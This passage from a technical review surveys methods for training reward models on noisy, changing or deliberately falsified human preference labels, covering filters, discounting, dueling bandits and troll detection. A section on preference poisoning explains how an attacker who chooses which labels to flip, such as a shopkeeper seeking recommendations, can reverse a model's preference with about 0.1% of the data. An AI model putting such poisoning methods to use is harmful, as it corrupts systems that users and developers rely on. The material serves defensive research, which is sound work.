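| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In ordinary training with squared error, C alone supplies 54% of the total gradient. SelectiveRM processes the batch as follows.

1. An existing language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar lists. This model stays frozen throughout training.
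2. The reward model predicts a rating for each answer.
3. The method calculates the cost of matching every rating with every prediction. The cost is the squared distance between the two answers plus the prediction error. Suppose the squared distance is 0.1 between similar answers and 1 between dissimilar ones. Matching C's rating with C's own prediction costs 0 + 0.49. Matching it with A's prediction costs 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, and matching it with E's costs 1 + 0.01 = 1.01.
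4. A solver finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the ratings, which Pan and colleagues call the mass quota. With a quota of 80%, it has to match four of the five ratings. It matches A, B, D and E with their own predictions, for a total of 0.10, and leaves out C.
5. The reward model trains on the matched ratings only, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

The quota removes C's rating. If the solver had to match all five ratings, C's would add 0.49 to the loss and the model would have to learn from it. The best quota in the experiments was roughly 1 minus the flip rate, so the developer needs a rough estimate of the fraction of labels that are wrong. A quota of 80% discards a fifth of the ratings even if all of them are correct.

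Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets after converting the scores to good-or-bad labels and flipping some of the training labels. They trained small networks on top of an existing reward model and measured the mean squared error against unaltered test labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | LabelWave | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
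| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.110 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error of the 17 methods compared. LabelWave, which only chooses when to stop training, achieved around 70% of SelectiveRM's improvement. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so stopping early avoids much of the harm.

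When the researchers removed parts of SelectiveRM, they found that the quota helped even without the comparison between similar answers. On HelpSteer, the error was 0.065 with only the quota, 0.067 with only the comparison and 0.063 with both. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the resulting reward models and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the safety of its answers. Compared with ordinary reward model training, SelectiveRM raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one set of harmful requests and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

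Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's error against the true preferences. The bound becomes tighter when the method leaves out wrong ratings, but it covers only the answers whose ratings the method keeps. A filter that discarded every difficult answer could therefore have a tight bound and still fail on difficult answers.

### Correcting labels with a few trusted ones

CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps all the ratings and corrects the loss with the error rates that it estimates from a few trusted ratings: μ for good answers marked as bad and ν for bad answers marked as good. If L₁ and L₀ are the ordinary losses for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, it replaces the loss for a thumbs-up with

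[(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

and the loss for a thumbs-down with

[(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

This equals the unbiased correction when μ and ν are equal, but it also allows each answer to have its own error rates. Suppose that, for one kind of answer, raters reject good ones 30% of the time and approve bad ones 10% of the time. The loss is then 1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀ for a thumbs-up and 1.17L₀ − 0.17L₁ for a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up counts for more because it is less likely to be a mistake.

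The correction amplifies ratings most where they are least reliable. If both error rates are 45%, a thumbs-up has the loss 5.5L₁ − 4.5L₀. The average over many ratings is right, but a single rating has a very large effect, and so does a small mistake in the estimated error rates. Estimating them at 40% instead of 45% would change the weights to 3 and −2. Pan and colleagues report that CleanRM outperforms other methods for handling noise, and that the improvement carries over to the language models trained with it.

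### What happens when the surprising label is right

A loss or filter that gives less weight to surprising labels depends on the model already being mostly right. The drawback is clear if raters completely reverse a preference. The table shows roughly how many new labels it takes to bring the reward gap back to zero, assuming each label moves the gap by a tenth of its gradient.

| Loss | Starting from a gap of 3 | Starting from a gap of 6 |
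|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 70 |
| R3M, λ = 0.75 | 43 | 83 |
| 10% random answers | 54 | 300 |
| Sigmoid | 260 | 4,200 |
| Ramp | Never | Never |

R3M's cap does little harm, because it limits the influence of surprising labels without eliminating it. The sigmoid loss makes a confident model almost impossible to correct. Doubling its step size to match the ordinary loss at a gap of zero would only halve these numbers. The ramp loss has no gradient beyond a gap of 1, so labels on this pair can't correct the model at all.

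Filters do worse than most of these losses when preferences change. Suppose that a fifth of the ratings in a batch reflect a new preference and the rest reflect preferences that haven't changed. If the model predicts that fifth worst, SelectiveRM with a quota of 80% will discard all of it, and the same will happen with the next batch.

A filter can also remove the labels of a minority with consistent preferences. If a quarter of raters prefer short answers, a well-trained model gives their labels a probability of 25%. A filter that removes every label below 30% removes all of them. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the model then learns that nobody likes short answers. CleanRM has a similar effect if its trusted ratings reflect only the majority's taste.

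SelectiveRM can also mishandle difficult cases by exchanging correct ratings between similar responses. Suppose a correct proof and a proof with a subtle error are only 0.1 apart in SelectiveRM's distance measure. Raters correctly mark them 1 and 0, but the model predicts 0.3 for the correct proof and 0.8 for the flawed one. Matching each rating with its own proof gives a total squared error of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Exchanging the ratings gives a total of only 0.14 + 0.19 = 0.33, including the 0.1 distance for each match, so the solver exchanges them. Training then pushes the flawed proof's score up and the correct proof's score down. Whether this happens in practice depends on how far apart the frozen model places such proofs.

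In some experiments, filters discarded useful labels. To test a simple filter, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model with DPO, kept only the pairs on which it had learned a large enough gap in favour of the chosen answer, and trained a second model on those pairs. Filtering raised the win rate from 57.7% to 62.6% for summaries but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% for dialogues. The filter may have removed mistakes from the summary data but real differences in taste from the dialogue data.

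Cho and colleagues trained separate models on the pairs GAPO treats as most reliable, the pairs it treats as least reliable, and a random selection. With 70% of the data, accuracy on test pairs was 74.7% for the most reliable pairs, 72.6% for the least reliable and 72.4% for the random ones, so the least reliable pairs were about as useful as random ones for learning preferences. But training on them changed the model more and, in a test with 30% of the data, produced worse answers on AlpacaEval 2, with a score of 9.8 against 12.8 for random pairs.

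The researchers acknowledge parts of this problem. Bukharin and colleagues write that where the true reward changes abruptly between similar outputs, R3M can treat the data as outliers, which doesn't improve learning there but protects it elsewhere. Cho and colleagues stress that GAPO's weights don't measure label quality, and their method reduces the influence of doubtful pairs without discarding any. Pan and colleagues note that SelectiveRM relies on correct ratings agreeing with those of similar answers, and that an adversary could produce false ratings that also agree with each other. All of this work concerns fixed preferences, and the tests of R3M, SelectiveRM, GAPO and the symmetric losses never changed what the simulated or real raters wanted.

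A developer can check what a filter is removing by showing a sample of the discarded pairs to new raters. Suppose raters make mistakes 10% of the time and otherwise agree. The new raters will repeat about 10% of the discarded labels if those labels were mistakes, and about 90% if they reflected a new preference that the model hasn't learned.

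## How can a reward model follow preferences that change?

Robust losses and filters treat a surprising label as a likely mistake. Methods for following changing preferences instead assume that every label was right when the rater gave it, but that some no longer match what the rater prefers. They therefore treat a surprising new label as evidence that older labels may be outdated.

### Forgetting old labels

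The simplest method multiplies each label's weight by a discount, g, for every time step since the rater gave it. If g is 0.95, a new label has a weight of 1, a label one step old has 0.95, and a label 20 steps old has 0.36. The weights add up to no more than 1/(1 − g), or 20, however long the history, so the learner relies on roughly the last 20 time steps.

Forgetting old labels makes estimates noisier when preferences haven't changed. Suppose one label arrives per time step and 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The noise in a weighted average depends on the squares of the weights, and with a long history it equals the noise in an ordinary average of (1 + g)/(1 − g) labels. For g = 0.95 that is 39 labels, so a learner with 1,000 labels gets the precision of only 39. The table shows this loss of precision alongside the benefit, measured by how many new labels it takes to bring the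 reward gap back to zero after raters completely reverse their preference.

| Weighting of 1,000 old labels | Typical error in the estimated 75% | New labels until the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| g = 0.99 | 3.1 points | 69 |
| g = 0.95 | 6.9 points | 14 |
| g = 0.9 | 9.9 points | 7 |

A sliding window instead counts the most recent labels equally and ignores the rest. A window of 39 labels is as noisy as a discount of 0.95, but it needs 20 new labels rather than 14 to bring the gap to zero. After 39 new labels, however, the window contains no old labels, while discounting still gives them 14% of the weight.

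Neither method raises its learning rate after surprising feedback. A discounted average moves by 1 − g times each prediction error, so g = 0.95 gives a constant learning rate of 0.05. No single value of g suits both sudden changes and stable periods. If preferences drift steadily, the estimate always lags behind. With g = 0.95, the evidence is on average 19 time steps old, so the estimate reflects what raters wanted about 19 steps ago.

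### Discounting in preference training

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies discounting to DPO. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the scores, and so the reward gaps, depend on time. Ordinary DPO ignores the dates of labels, so it treats a label that was correct two years ago and is wrong today as noise.

The method estimates only the scores at the present time, T, so it multiplies each label's ordinary loss, calculated with the present scores, by g^(T − t − 1), where t is the label's date. It needs the date of every label, but no change to the model and no extra computation. Discounting offsets the large influence that contradicting labels normally have in training. If g is 0.95 and a label that contradicts a score gap of 3 is 60 steps old, discounting reduces its gradient from 0.95 to 0.044, slightly less than that of a new label that agrees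 with the gap.

The paper's guarantee limits the reward that the trained model loses compared with the best model for present preferences. It assumes that scores are weighted sums of D known features, that every time step has some labels, and that the developer knows a limit, B, on how far the weights move in total. The timing of the movement is free: one jump of 2 uses up as much of B as 100 steps of 0.02 in the same direction. With

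g = 1 − √(B / (DT)),

the loss after n labels is at most of the order of D × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

The assumptions also limit the number of labels per time step, so a larger n requires a longer history. If preferences drift at a steady pace, the total change B grows in proportion to n, and the bound rises as labels accumulate. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for preferences that change and then settle.

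Son and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices whose true weights rotated to new values during the middle third of 100 time steps. The formula gives a discount of about 0.94 for this setting, but final accuracy was about the same for any discount from 0.5 to 0.9. A sliding window eventually matched discounting, but took longer to train even with the best window length.

For tests with Llama-2 7B, the researchers simulated changing preferences in three ways:

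- They took survey questions on global issues and moved the preferred answers gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting gave accuracies above 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- They labeled 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with one reward model up to a change point and with a different reward model afterwards. Discounting was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary DPO when the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs.
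- They labeled pairs from HH-RLHF first for helpfulness and later for safety. When the switch was gradual, discounting led by more than 10 points.

The weights explain the second result. If the change comes at step 81 of 100 and reverses every label, 80% of the labels are out of date, and a model trained with ordinary DPO learns the old preference. A discount of 0.95 gives the last 20 steps 65% of the total weight, so the model learns the new preference instead. The researchers also added the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the change, but this did not help much.

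When preferences did not change, discounting matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, and the paper concludes that the method loses no performance when preferences are stable. But that dataset had about 100 labels per time step, so a discount of 0.95 still left the equivalent of about 3,900 labels out of 10,000. The result suggests that 3,900 labels were nearly enough for the task. At the same discount, a developer with ten labels per time step would have the equivalent of about 390.

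In the helpfulness and safety test, Son and colleagues also set the discount using the time of the change, which a developer would not know. Their formula gave labels from before a sudden switch at most about 1% of the weight of new ones. Finding the time of the change is a separate problem, and it is especially hard when the labels contain outliers.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting reduces the weight of all feedback at the same rate as it ages, so the learner also forgets preferences that haven't changed. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose forgetting only where predictions have failed. Their system chooses among answers from several language models and learns from the user's score for the chosen answer.

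The system represents each combination of user and answer as a list of features, and keeps a running record of how much evidence it has for each direction in feature space. Ordinarily this record only grows, so the system becomes permanently confident about features it has often seen. *PEARL* makes the record reversible:

1. The system predicts a score for each answer and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it sometimes tries answers it knows less about. The bonus is proportional to the recent average error for that user.
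2. After the user rates the chosen answer, the system becomes more certain about that answer's features, as usual.
3. If the prediction error is larger than the user's recent average, the system restores uncertainty along the same features, in proportion to the square of the error. The restored uncertainty cannot exceed what the system started with.
4. The average error is updated to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the new error, and the system periodically retrains its scores on recent ratings.

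Suppose the average error for a user is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system predicts 0.8 for an answer that the user rates 0.3. The error of 0.5 triggers the third step, and the average error jumps to 0.38. The system then explores almost four times as much for this user.

A single slip would have the same effect. The paper proves that the average error responds within one interaction, but it responds this quickly to any surprise. The third step occurred in about 40% of interactions, which suggests that ordinary variation often triggers it. However, a false alarm does limited damage because it raises the system's uncertainty without directly changing its scores.

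Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the system on ratings from 1,500 people in PRISM, after artificially reversing some preferences. With moderate change, it scored 3 to 10 points out of 100 higher than learners that used windows or discounting, and 4.0 points higher than a learner that always chose the answer with the best predicted score. Without changes, it did about as well as that last learner. A model that never updated scored 48.0, worse than the 53.7 from choosing at random, because it kept confidently choosing answers users no longer preferred.

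The reward model of Sun and colleagues adapts to examples without retraining, so a developer could follow a change in preferences by replacing the examples. The developer would still have to decide which ones are out of date.

### What changing preferences cost

A learner that also chooses which outputs people compare has a further difficulty, because it learns nothing new about options it has stopped showing. Researchers study this case as the non-stationary dueling bandit problem. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two of K options and sees which one a person prefers. Its regret for the round is how far the best current option's chance of beating each pick exceeds 50%, averaged over the two picks. If the best option would win 70% of the time against both, the regret is 0.2. The regret is zero if the learner picks the best option twice, and it can't exceed 0.5 in any round.

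The learner is compared with the best option at each moment. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, show why this matters with two options that swap ranks halfway through. A learner that always picks the first option does as well as any fixed choice, but it loses 0.5 in every round after the swap.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measure change in two ways. S is the number of times that any preference changes. V is the total amount of change, adding up over the rounds the largest shift in any pair's win probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of

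√(SKT) or V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

A rough argument gives both formulas. Learning which of K options is best over L rounds adds regret of about √(KL). With S changes, the learner has to start again about S times, each time for T/S rounds, so the total regret is about S × √(KT/S) = √(SKT). For 10 options, 10,000 rounds and four changes, this is about 630, where the maximum possible is 5,000. Regret doubles when there are four times as many changes.

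Gradual drift makes the first formula useless, because something changes in every round. Suppose the learner starts afresh every L rounds. Relearning adds T√(K/L) to the total regret, and relying on old evidence between restarts adds about LV. Restarting more often increases the first term but reduces the second. If support for one option falls from 90% to 10% over the 10,000 rounds, V is 0.8, and the two terms are equal when L is about 1,160. Each is then about 930, which matches the second formula. A developer faces the same trade-off when choosing a discount.

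Saha and Gupta's algorithm follows changing preferences without ever restarting. Two copies of a learner each pick one of the two options to be compared. A copy raises an option's weight when that option wins, and picks heavily weighted options more often. In every round, it also gives each option a tiny share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly once people begin to prefer it. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

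### When the amount of change is unknown

The algorithm needs S or V in advance to set its learning rate. If S is unknown, Saha and Gupta's bound worsens to S√(KT). In the example with four changes, the bound doubles to about 1,260. With 16 changes, it is about 5,060, which is more than the learner could lose.

Kleine Buening and Saha removed this requirement. Their algorithm keeps a list of good options and drops one when another would have beaten it by a large enough margin over some stretch of rounds. If no options are left, preferences must have changed, and the algorithm restarts. At random times it brings back dropped options to check whether they have improved. Their bound counts only changes in which option is best. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time while B and C take turns beating each other, Saha and Gupta count a change in every round, and Kleine Buening and Saha count none.

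Even a change in the best option may matter little, for example if the old favorite remains almost as good. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) therefore counts a shift only once every option has built up substantial regret since the previous shift. The paper asks whether a learner can achieve regret of order √(KLT), where L is now the unknown number of these significant shifts.

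How well a learner can follow changing preferences depends on how the preferences between different pairs fit together. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides between two rankings. In the first, A always beats C, but A beats B and B beats C only slightly more than half the time. The second reverses all three preferences. Always choosing B would lose almost nothing, so there are no significant shifts. But over many rounds every pair looks like an even match, so the learner has no way to identify B as the safe choice. Suk and Agarwal prove that any algorithm can lose at least T/8 over T rounds in such cases, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds.

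Two conditions together exclude these cases. If people prefer A to B and B to C, then A's margin over C (its win rate minus 50%) must be at least as large as either of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. Under these conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves the target without knowing L. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then under the model A beats C 94% of the time. The margins are 30, 30 and 44 points, and 44 lies between 30 and 60.

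This is encouraging for reward models, provided people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the theory covers a fixed list of options that the learner can compare repeatedly. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so its reward model has to infer from other answers whether people still like an answer they used to prefer.

### Learning from corrections

Personal assistants can get more informative feedback than a preference label, because a user can say what the assistant should have done. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store each user's preferences as short notes. The agent asks a question before acting if its notes don't make clear what the user wants, and it rewrites the notes if the user corrects it afterward.

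Asking questions beforehand is provably not enough when preferences change. Suppose a user wants Coke until some unknown round and Sprite afterwards, but every request looks the same. An agent with a note that the user wants Coke sees no ambiguity, so it has no reason to ask. If it also ignores corrections, its choices can't depend on when the preference changed. If the change is equally likely to happen at any round, even the best such agent serves the wrong drink in about a quarter of all rounds on average, so its errors grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that rewrites its note after the first error makes at most one error per change, however many rounds there are.

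The second half of the proof assumes that each correction is truthful and reveals the right action. Rewriting a note is equivalent to using a learning rate of 1, which is ideal when feedback is perfect but fragile when it isn't. Suppose there are two drinks and the user's feedback is wrong 5% of the time, sometimes rejecting the right drink and sometimes accepting the wrong one. The agent then serves the wrong drink in about 5% of rounds even if the preference never changes, so errors again grow in proportion to T. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not handle mistaken feedback.

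The researchers tested the agents on household tasks and online shopping. They used language models to simulate the users in the household tasks and a fixed set of rules to judge each purchase in the shopping tasks. After the agents learned one set of preferences, the researchers replaced it with another, let the agents learn again, and tested them without feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly before and after the change.

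| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because its outdated notes kept it from asking. In the shopping tasks, it improved but finished 14 points behind the agent that used both kinds of feedback.

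Numerical ratings are harder to follow because they don't show what the user wanted instead. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) built a system that summarizes product reviews and learns which aspects of a product a user cares about. If the user rates a summary above their recent average, the system gives more weight to the aspects that the summary emphasized. If the rating is below average, it gives them less. In a simulation where the user's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the system's estimates followed with a lag, since each rating arrives only after the system has chosen a summary. Roy and colleagues plot this lag but don't quantify it.

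A version of the system that always selected the review sentences with the best predicted match recovered poorly, probably because it kept showing sentences about the old aspect and so gathered little evidence about the new one. A version that selected sentences partly at random recovered better. The system's learning rate falls as ratings accumulate, which should make it slower to follow a late change.

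### How realistic are the simulated changes?

All of these experiments used simulated changes in preferences. Son and colleagues blended the opinions of two countries or switched between reward models, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed recorded preferences, Liang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of imaginary users, and Roy and colleagues changed a list of numbers. To test whether its method could follow changes, *ARF-RLHF* (2025) switched datasets every 500 training steps, for example from general instructions to mathematics problems. These switches changed the topic of the conversation at least as much as they changed preferences.

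Simulation lets researchers know the right answer, but it also removes much of the difficulty. If they simulate a change in preferences by replacing one reward model with another, any label that contradicts the new model is out of date rather than mistaken. A method can then score well by trusting every new label, which is a bad policy when a quarter of labels may be mistakes. Simulated changes are also usually large and lasting, whereas real ones might be slight, reverse after a month or affect only some users. Roy and colleagues also tested their summaries on 61 people, who preferred the personalized version 69.9% of the time, but this study didn't test whether the system could follow a change in preferences.

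None of these experiments followed the same people's preferences over months. The discounting method in *Right Now, Wrong Then* only requires a dataset to add the date of each label. A dataset for testing these methods would also need to follow the same people, so that a change in the mix of raters isn't mistaken for a change in preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that values vary within individuals over time as well as between them, and that most systems described as adapting to human values don't track this.

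*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a rating given during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of the answer come later. A user might praise confident advice today and regret following it later. Their second rating would then differ from the first because they know more, even if what they want from advice hasn't changed. A learner that gives older ratings less weight would correctly favor the second rating, but it would also discount other early ratings that the user still stands by.

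## What can be done about raters who mislead the learner on purpose?

A learner that follows changing preferences has to trust new labels, and someone who wants to mislead it can exploit that trust. A steady stream of false labels can look exactly like a change in preferences. The right defense depends on what the people behind the bad labels are trying to do:

- Careless raters answer at random, so their mistakes fall on both sides.
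- Trolls give wrong answers on purpose, usually on most of what they rate, without aiming at a particular result.
- Strategic raters have a real preference and exaggerate it. Someone who thinks an answer deserves 7 out of 10 might give it a 10 to pull up an average of 5.
- Attackers want one specific result and choose which labels to falsify in order to get it.

### Why a chosen falsehood does more harm

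Raters who choose which labels to flip can reverse the order of two outputs with far fewer false labels than random flipping, which leaves the same output ahead at any rate below 50%. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, and 100 of them compare an answer that recommends a certain shop with an answer that doesn't. Raters preferred the recommendation in 40 of the 100. If raters flip 1% of all labels at random, about one of these 100 labels changes. A shopkeeper who can choose which labels to flip needs 11 flips, or about 0.1% of the dataset, to turn a 60–40 majority against the recommendation into a 51–49 majority for it.

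Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that, in a simplified form of DPO, an attacker can choose label flips whose effects add up in one direction, and that the attacker needs more flips when the unaltered labels oppose the intended result more strongly. The overall share of false labels is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and topics with few labels are the most exposed.

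### Limiting what a fixed number of false labels can do

A developer rarely knows which labels an attacker will falsify, but may be able to guess how many. Theorists call this number the corruption budget, C, and look for algorithms that perform well no matter which C labels the attacker falsifies. If a platform accepts at most ten labels per account and the developer expects no more than ten dishonest accounts, C is 100.

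*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) applies this idea to dueling bandits, where the learner chooses which two outputs a person compares. Each output's score is a weighted sum of d known features. In every round, the adversary sees both outputs and the honest label before deciding whether to flip the label.

The algorithm limits the influence of each label according to how much the learner already knows about the pair:

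1. From a running record of past evidence, like the one in *PEARL*, it calculates its uncertainty, u, about the reward gap between the two outputs. A pair that resembles many earlier pairs has a small u, and an unfamiliar pair has a large one.
2. It gives the label a weight of min(1, α/u), where α is a constant of about √d/C.
3. It refits the scores to all the labels so far, using these weights.

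In ordinary fitting, a false label does the most damage where the learner is uncertain, because labels move the estimate furthest there. The weights limit each label's effect on the estimate to about α, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. Together, the C false labels can therefore move the estimate by at most αC = √d, which is about as large as the error that random variation in honest labels causes.

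The total regret of the algorithm over T rounds is at most of the order of

d√T + dC,

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the link between scores and choices. Regret here is how far the scores of the two chosen outputs fall short of the best available score, added up over all rounds. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 1,000. A budget of 100 false labels adds another 1,000, and a budget of 1,000 adds 10,000. Some earlier algorithms for numerical rewards had a bound of the order of dC√T. With 100 false labels that comes to 100,000, which is more than the learner could possibly lose.

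Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. This limit is serious when the number of false labels grows with the amount of feedback. If 1% of labels are false no matter how many the developer collects, dC grows in proportion to T, and the average loss per round never falls to zero.

The formula leaves out a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into probabilities. This factor can be large under the Bradley-Terry model, where it is 22 if gaps can reach 3 and 405 if they can reach 6. A second algorithm in the paper removes this factor from the part of the bound that grows with √T, but not from the part that depends on C. An adversary can save its flips for pairs with a large gap, where the curve is nearly flat, so a small change in the share of labels implies a large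 change in the gap.

The developer also has to choose C in advance. The bound rises with the guess, and a guess that is too high makes the algorithm discount honest labels too much. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to T. A natural compromise is √T, or 100 in 10,000 rounds, because it makes the two terms of the bound equal. Di and colleagues cite a proof, for a similar problem, that no algorithm can protect against many more false labels than this and still be nearly optimal when every label is honest.

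### When labels also arrive late

Some labels arrive long after the choice they concern, for example when a user follows advice and rates it a week later. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends the method to this case and obtains regret of the order of

d(√T + C + D).

D is the average delay in rounds if delays are random, and the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls them. In the example with 10 features, random delays that average 100 rounds add 1,000 to the bound, and so does a total delay of 10,000 rounds distributed by an adversary. A hundred false labels add the same amount.

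Late labels and false labels could easily make each other worse. When many labels have yet to arrive, each one that has arrived has more influence, including the false ones. The bound would then contain a C × D term. Oh avoids this by calculating the uncertainty from every pair the learner has shown, including pairs whose labels have not arrived. The algorithm needs an estimate of C + D, but the developer does not have to know whether the delays are random or deliberate. A matching lower bound shows that the penalty for random delays is unavoidable. For deliberate delays, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √d.

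In simulations with 25 false labels and an average delay of 100 rounds, the extended method had lower regret than the original. The simulated adversary knew when to falsify a label and when to hold one back, but the true preferences never changed.

### What this costs an honest rater with news

The weight depends on the pair, not the label, so a label that contradicts the reward model gets the same weight as one that agrees with it. This avoids the main problem with losses and filters that discount surprising labels. But an honest label on an unfamiliar pair gets the same low weight as a false one.

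Suppose there are 10 features and a budget of 100 false labels, so α is about 0.03. A user of a coding assistant is the first to rate answers in a new programming language, and u is 1 for the pair. At full weight, this first label would move the reward gap from 0 to 0.40 and raise the predicted chance that the next rater agrees from 50% to 60%. At a weight of 0.03, it would move the gap to only 0.016 and the prediction to 50.4%. About 30 users would have to give the same label to have the effect of one label at full weight.

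Being cautious about labels on new kinds of output is awkward, because an honest rater probably knows more about those outputs than the reward model does. The algorithm also picks pairs partly because it is uncertain about them, then discounts the labels it gets. The discount grows if labels also arrive late. With an average delay of 100 rounds, α falls by half and the developer would need about 60 users.

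Oh urges developers to calibrate such methods to avoid filtering out legitimate minority feedback as adversarial noise. Developers can reduce this risk by giving full weight to raters whose honesty they have already checked, since the budget only has to cover labels that might be false. They can also reduce it by seeking out more raters as soon as an unfamiliar kind of output appears.

### Judging raters instead of ratings

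A corruption budget does not account for who supplied each label. If a platform records this, a rater's other labels can help it judge whether to trust the next one.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at Meta AI in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took chatbot messages that people had already classified as safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls. They trained a small classifier on 200 of these labels.

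To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts and used a model trained on the other parts to predict the labels in each. They then compared several ways of using the disagreements:

- Per-example removal drops every label that contradicts the prediction.
- Per-user removal drops everything from a user whose labels contradict the predictions too often.
- Combined removal drops the worst users entirely, and then drops contradicting labels from everyone else.
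- A soft score averages the model's confidence in a label with its average confidence in the same user's other labels, and drops labels with a low result.

With equal weights in the soft score, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2.

The table shows the error rate on correctly labeled test messages, balanced so that guessing would give 50% errors. Ordinary trolls flipped 80% of their labels. Lazy trolls answered at random 80% of the time. "Always safe" trolls marked everything as safe. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a model to recognize, and marked them all as safe.

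| Method | No trolls | Ordinary | Lazy | Always safe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 31 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Per-example removal | 5 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| Per-user removal | 6 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 38 |
| Combined removal | 5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Soft score | 4 | 15 | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary trolls did about twice as much damage as lazy ones, mostly because lazy trolls answer at random and so get half their labels right. Knowing who supplied a label helped only when the label itself was also checked. Per-user removal did worse than per-example removal against ordinary trolls because it also discarded the fifth of their labels that were correct. Combining the two methods worked much better than either alone, although nearly half of the examples flagged this way were not troll data.

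Every removal method worsened the results against gaslight trolls. The training data contained no correctly labeled messages of the kind these trolls submitted, so nothing in it contradicted their labels. A reward model would have the same weakness if one group supplied all the labels on a topic.

Ju and colleagues also studied messages that the public sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of these messages to be poor, and 42% of the poor ones, or 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, the soft score identified bad ones more accurately than judging each message alone did. But these users gave no ratings. The result shows that people who send one bad message tend to send others, which makes it plausible that people who give one false rating also give others.

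### Learning from consistent trolls

All of these filters rely on honest users outnumbering dishonest ones, or at least agreeing with one another more. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrows a different approach from essay grading, where some markers are stricter than others. Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups while estimating how each user behaves. It starts with a rough guess at the groups and estimates how often each user labels messages in each group "safe". It then uses those estimates to reassign the messages, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

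If a rater's error rate is known, a troll who reliably gives the wrong answer is as informative as a helper who reliably gives the right one. Suppose four trolls, who flip 95% of their labels, call a message safe, and one helper, who is right 95% of the time, calls it unsafe. A majority vote would label the message safe. With the error rates taken into account, each of the five labels multiplies the odds that the message is unsafe by 19 (0.95/0.05), for a total factor of about 2.5 million. By contrast, a troll who answers at random 95% of the time is right in 52.5% of cases, so their label changes the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

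Ilagan tested the method with 50 simulated users and 200 messages, each rated by five users. When 90% of users were trolls, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy if the trolls flipped 95% of their labels, but it was inaccurate, and sometimes worse than a majority vote, if they mostly answered at random. The method needs more labels, since each user had to rate 20 messages on average. Ilagan did not compare it directly with Meta's filters.

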